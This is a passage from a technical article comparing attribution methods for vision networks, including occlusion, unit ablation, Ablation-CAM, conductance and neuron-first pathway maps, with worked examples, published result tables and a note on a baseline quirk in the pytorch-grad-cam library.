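| Unit | Difference with the unit at zero | Whole-image value put into the covered run | Covered-image value put into the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
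| $b$ | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The 3 points for $b$ show how the zero version can mislead. Unit $b$ has the same value in both images, so it can't carry any information about $p_1$. Holding it at zero lowers the output for the whole image from 5 to 2 and leaves the output for the covered image at 0, so covering the region lowers the output by 2 instead of 5. The zero version measures how much a unit alters the region's effect, including by setting the level at which other units operate. Exchanging values between the two images is a better test of how much of the effect passes through the unit. It also avoids choosing a separate replacement for the activation, though it still depends on what covers the pixels.

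*Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) connects such replacements to mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a treatment's effect among the variables it acts through. One of its measures changes a single intermediate variable to its new value and keeps the others at their old ones, as in the last column. Those shares add up to 6, so matching the total of 5 requires a remainder of −1, which is attributed to the units jointly.

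Dividing a share by the total gives a fraction, but it need not lie between 0 and 1. *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* treats values outside that range as a sign of interaction between layers, finds none, and concludes that its encoders behave almost linearly. This doesn't follow if no connections bypass the frozen layer, because freezing the whole layer then blocks every change and the fraction is 1 however nonlinear the network is. For single units, even a linear network can produce values outside the range. If the output is $2h_1 - h_2$ and both units copy one patch, covering the patch lowers the output by 1 point, of which $h_1$ accounts for 2 and $h_2$ for −1.

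### Ablation-CAM: placing a channel's importance on the image

Zeroing a channel gives a number with no location. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, turned these numbers into a class map by using them to weight the channels' own feature maps. With $f$ as the class score and $h_k(x)$ as the whole feature map of channel $k$, usually from the last convolutional layer, the map is

$$L(x) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\, h_k(x)\Big), \qquad w_k = \frac{f(x) - f(x \text{ with } h_k = 0)}{f(x)}.$$

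The weight is the relative fall in the score. Dividing by $f(x)$ doesn't change which places have the largest weights as long as the score is positive, but a negative score reverses the sign of every weight.

Grad-CAM builds the same kind of map but weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score. This weighting fails when the output is saturated, meaning small changes no longer affect it. Zeroing a channel is a large change, so it can still reveal the channel's effect. Desai and Ramaswamy found that in photographs that saturated the output for "person" or "horse", Grad-CAM also highlighted objects of other classes, while their own maps separated the classes better.

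The ImageNet comparison of the methods kept only the highest-ranked pixels of each image and measured how far the network's confidence in the class fell. A smaller fall means the map's highest-ranked pixels contain more of the evidence for the class.

| Network | Pixels kept | Average fall, Ablation-CAM | Average fall, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 30% | 38.85% | 43.36% |
| VGG-16 | 50% | 34.45% | 40.28% |
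| AlexNet | 20% | 76.38% | 80.65% |
| AlexNet | 50% | 76.62% | 80.42% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 31.01% | 31.70% |

The advantage is consistent but modest, and it nearly disappears for ResNet-50. Desai and Ramaswamy expected this because ResNet-50 has no stack of fully connected layers after its feature maps. It averages each map and applies a linear readout, so Grad-CAM's weight for a channel is proportional to $v_k$, while Ablation-CAM's weight is proportional to $v_k$ times the channel's average activation. The two methods' heatmaps should therefore be similar but not identical.

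In the AlexNet rows, the network lost more than three quarters of its confidence even when shown half of the image, almost the same loss as when shown a fifth. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute this to AlexNet's weaker generalisation. The removed areas may also disturb the network in themselves, as grey dots can when the network has not been retrained.

Ablation-CAM places an ablation result where the channel is active in the image, which may not be where the pixels that drive the channel are. It also uses a baseline of zero. In the opening example, on the image (1, 1), $b$ has the largest weight, 0.6, and $c$ has a weight of 0, so the map would still miss $c$, the unit responsible for most of the occlusion effect.

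### A very negative "zero"

Many people who use Ablation-CAM will encounter it through Jacob Gildenblat's library pytorch-grad-cam. Its original GitHub repository, jacobgil/pytorch-grad-cam, had 11,641 stars in September 2025, according to the open-source software index ecosyste.ms. The *Introduction* in the library's documentation describes the method as zeroing activations and measuring the drop in the output.

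The code does this only if the lowest activation in the layer is exactly zero, as is common after a ReLU. Otherwise it replaces the channel with a value ten million below the lowest activation, which departs from the paper, as noted in a code comment. With a linear readout, the score then falls by roughly ten million times $v_k$, regardless of the channel's activation on that image. In a deeper network, such a value could overwhelm everything else in the next layer.

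When the code processes several channels in one batch, it looks up the lowest activation again after each replacement, so each channel receives a value about ten million lower than the previous one. Two channels with equal readout weights could then get very different importance scores because of their order in the batch. Anyone using the library on a layer with negative activations, as in most vision transformers, should choose the replacement value explicitly.

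The library also includes *Score CAM* (2020), which weights the same feature maps by using each one to alter the input image and measuring the effect on the output. It therefore depends on a pixel baseline, whereas Ablation-CAM depends on an activation baseline.

### Conductance: following a unit from a baseline image

Instead of comparing two images directly, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, follow the network along a straight path from a baseline image $x'$ to the actual image $x$. At each step, they multiply the change in a unit by the output's sensitivity to that unit, and then add up the products. For unit $k$ and pixels $x_i$, this "conductance" is

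$$\text{Cond}_k(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial h_k}\, \frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Leaving out the sum over $i$ gives the part of each pixel's effect that flows through the unit. The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. A unit that stays constant along the path has zero conductance, so constant offsets like $b$ don't contribute.

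Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline, but the formula also works with the covered image. With that baseline, only the covered pixels change along the path, and the conductances add up to the region's occlusion effect. For $p_1$ in the opening example, the conductances are 2, 0 and 4. With the extra ReLU, the output along the path is $\text{ReLU}(6\alpha - 1)$, which is zero for the first sixth of the path. Units $a$ and $c$ then receive five sixths of their former shares, about 1.67 and 3.33, which add up to the occlusion effect of 5. Two interchangeable copies of a unit get half each, as they do with Shapley values.

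Conductance therefore reconciles the two tests better than any of the subtractions, but it depends on every image along the path, and most of these are partly faded pictures unlike anything in training. The choice of baseline can also hide a unit. With a black baseline, the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and both patches brighten together, so $c$ never activates and its conductance is zero.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other scores on an Inception classifier and on a network that rates the sentiment of text. The three include gradient × activation, which multiplies a unit's activation by the slope of the output at the actual input, and internal influence, which averages that slope along the path but leaves out how much the unit changes. For the classifier, they took the ten highest-scoring filters for each of 100 images, zeroed each filter, and correlated its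 score with the resulting fall in the class score.

| Importance score | Correlation with ablation, images | Correlation with ablation, text |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Gradient × activation scores highest because it is a linear estimate of zeroing's effect, and Dhamdhere and colleagues call its advantage an artefact of the test. Their objection is reasonable, but it also means the test can't show that conductance is the better measure. If ablation misses a unit like $c$, a measure that detects the unit will agree less well with ablation. The low result for raw activation is easier to interpret, since a ReLU unit's activation is never negative, even when the unit lowers the score.

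They also zeroed filters cumulatively in order of conductance. On average, zeroing 3.7 of the 5,484 filters in the layers they studied was enough to change the classifier's answer, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Zeroing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only five images. They give no such count for gradient × activation, which would have been the more demanding comparison.

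A separate test did favour conductance over gradient × activation. A simple classifier had to distinguish five ImageNet classes using only a few filters selected by one of the two methods. With five filters, its accuracy averaged 68.9% when conductance selected them and 56.9% when gradient × activation did. With 20 filters, the averages were closer, at 87.8% and 84.4%. This shows that conductance finds filters that are informative about a class, but not that the original network relies on them.

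### From important neurons back to pixels

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, score neurons before pixels. They use two neuron scores. One is the size of gradient × activation, and the other integrates the gradient as activations rise from zero to their actual values, which approximates a Shapley value. They keep the highest-scoring neurons, 10% of them in VGG-16 and 30% in ResNet-50, and freeze the rest at their values for the image. They then compute the map from the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, taken through the neurons they kept.

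ROAR tests the maps by removing the highest-ranked pixels and retraining the network. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve for CIFAR-10 and for Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. Lower values are better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Integrated gradients on neurons | 0.574 | 0.099 |
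| Integrated gradients on neurons, smoothed | 0.524 | 0.090 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.584 | 0.096 |

Scoring neurons first worked much better than scoring pixels directly, and it roughly matched Grad-CAM while giving a much finer map. Khakzar and colleagues suggest it did better than pixel scoring because removing one pixel of an object changes little when its neighbours show the same thing, whereas a neuron already responds to a group of related pixels. The approach therefore helps when occlusion misses evidence because the image repeats it.

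Some of the gain may come from the shape of the maps, since smoothing alone helped and the published table doesn't include smoothed pixel-based scores. A fairer test would smooth both sets of scores.

Khakzar and colleagues argue that zero is a better baseline for neurons than black is for pixels, because a ReLU neuron's output of zero means its feature is missing. They call a neuron "dead" if it outputs zero on the current image, and prove that a dead neuron's Shapley value is zero. This follows from using zero as the baseline, and single ablations give dead neurons a score of zero for the same reason. In the opening example, $b$ would get a high score but add nothing to the pixel map, because no pixel affects it. Unit $c$ would get a score of zero. The method therefore removes the disagreement with occlusion over $b$ but keeps the one over $c$.

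A pruning experiment by Khakzar and colleagues shows that silent neurons can matter after an intervention. They built an algorithm to remove active neurons while preserving the network's answer. In VGG-16, 10% of the neurons remained, and about 69% of those had been silent on the original image. They exclude such neurons as artificial when explaining the intact network's answer, but an explanation of the occlusion effect has to include any silent units that the cover switches on.

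### Intervening on images and units in recent vision models

Some recent studies run both tests on the same model without combining them. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs the image patches where a feature is most active, blurs random patches as a control, and separately suppresses the feature inside the classifier. (A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.) Even if both interventions lower the score, the patch may still affect it mostly through other features. The missing fourth run is one where the patch is blurred while the feature is suppressed.

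*Inference Dynamics* (2026) removes a visual cue from the same location at different depths of an image classifier. Covering pixels removes the evidence before any layer has processed it, whereas removing the cue later leaves whatever other parts of the network have already taken from it. The paper also describes a way to measure what one patch contributes, by inserting its internal representation into a run on a neutral image. The chosen neutral image then has the same role as the grey square in occlusion.

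*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closest to measuring a region's effect through one component. It uses a generative model to remove an object from a photograph and fill in the background, then runs a vision-language model on both versions. It copies activations from the run with the object into the run without it, one attention head at a time, and measures how much of the difference in output each head restores. The heads with the largest effects were in the early to middle layers of the model LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL.

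Many heads had negative values, especially in InternVL, meaning that restoring their activations made the output worse. The paper suggests that activations from the two images may be incompatible. The heads could also normally push the output away from the correct answer. Copying activations in the other direction, from the run without the object into the run with it, would help to distinguish these explanations. The output should improve if the heads normally push it away from the correct answer, but get worse again if the activations are incompatible.
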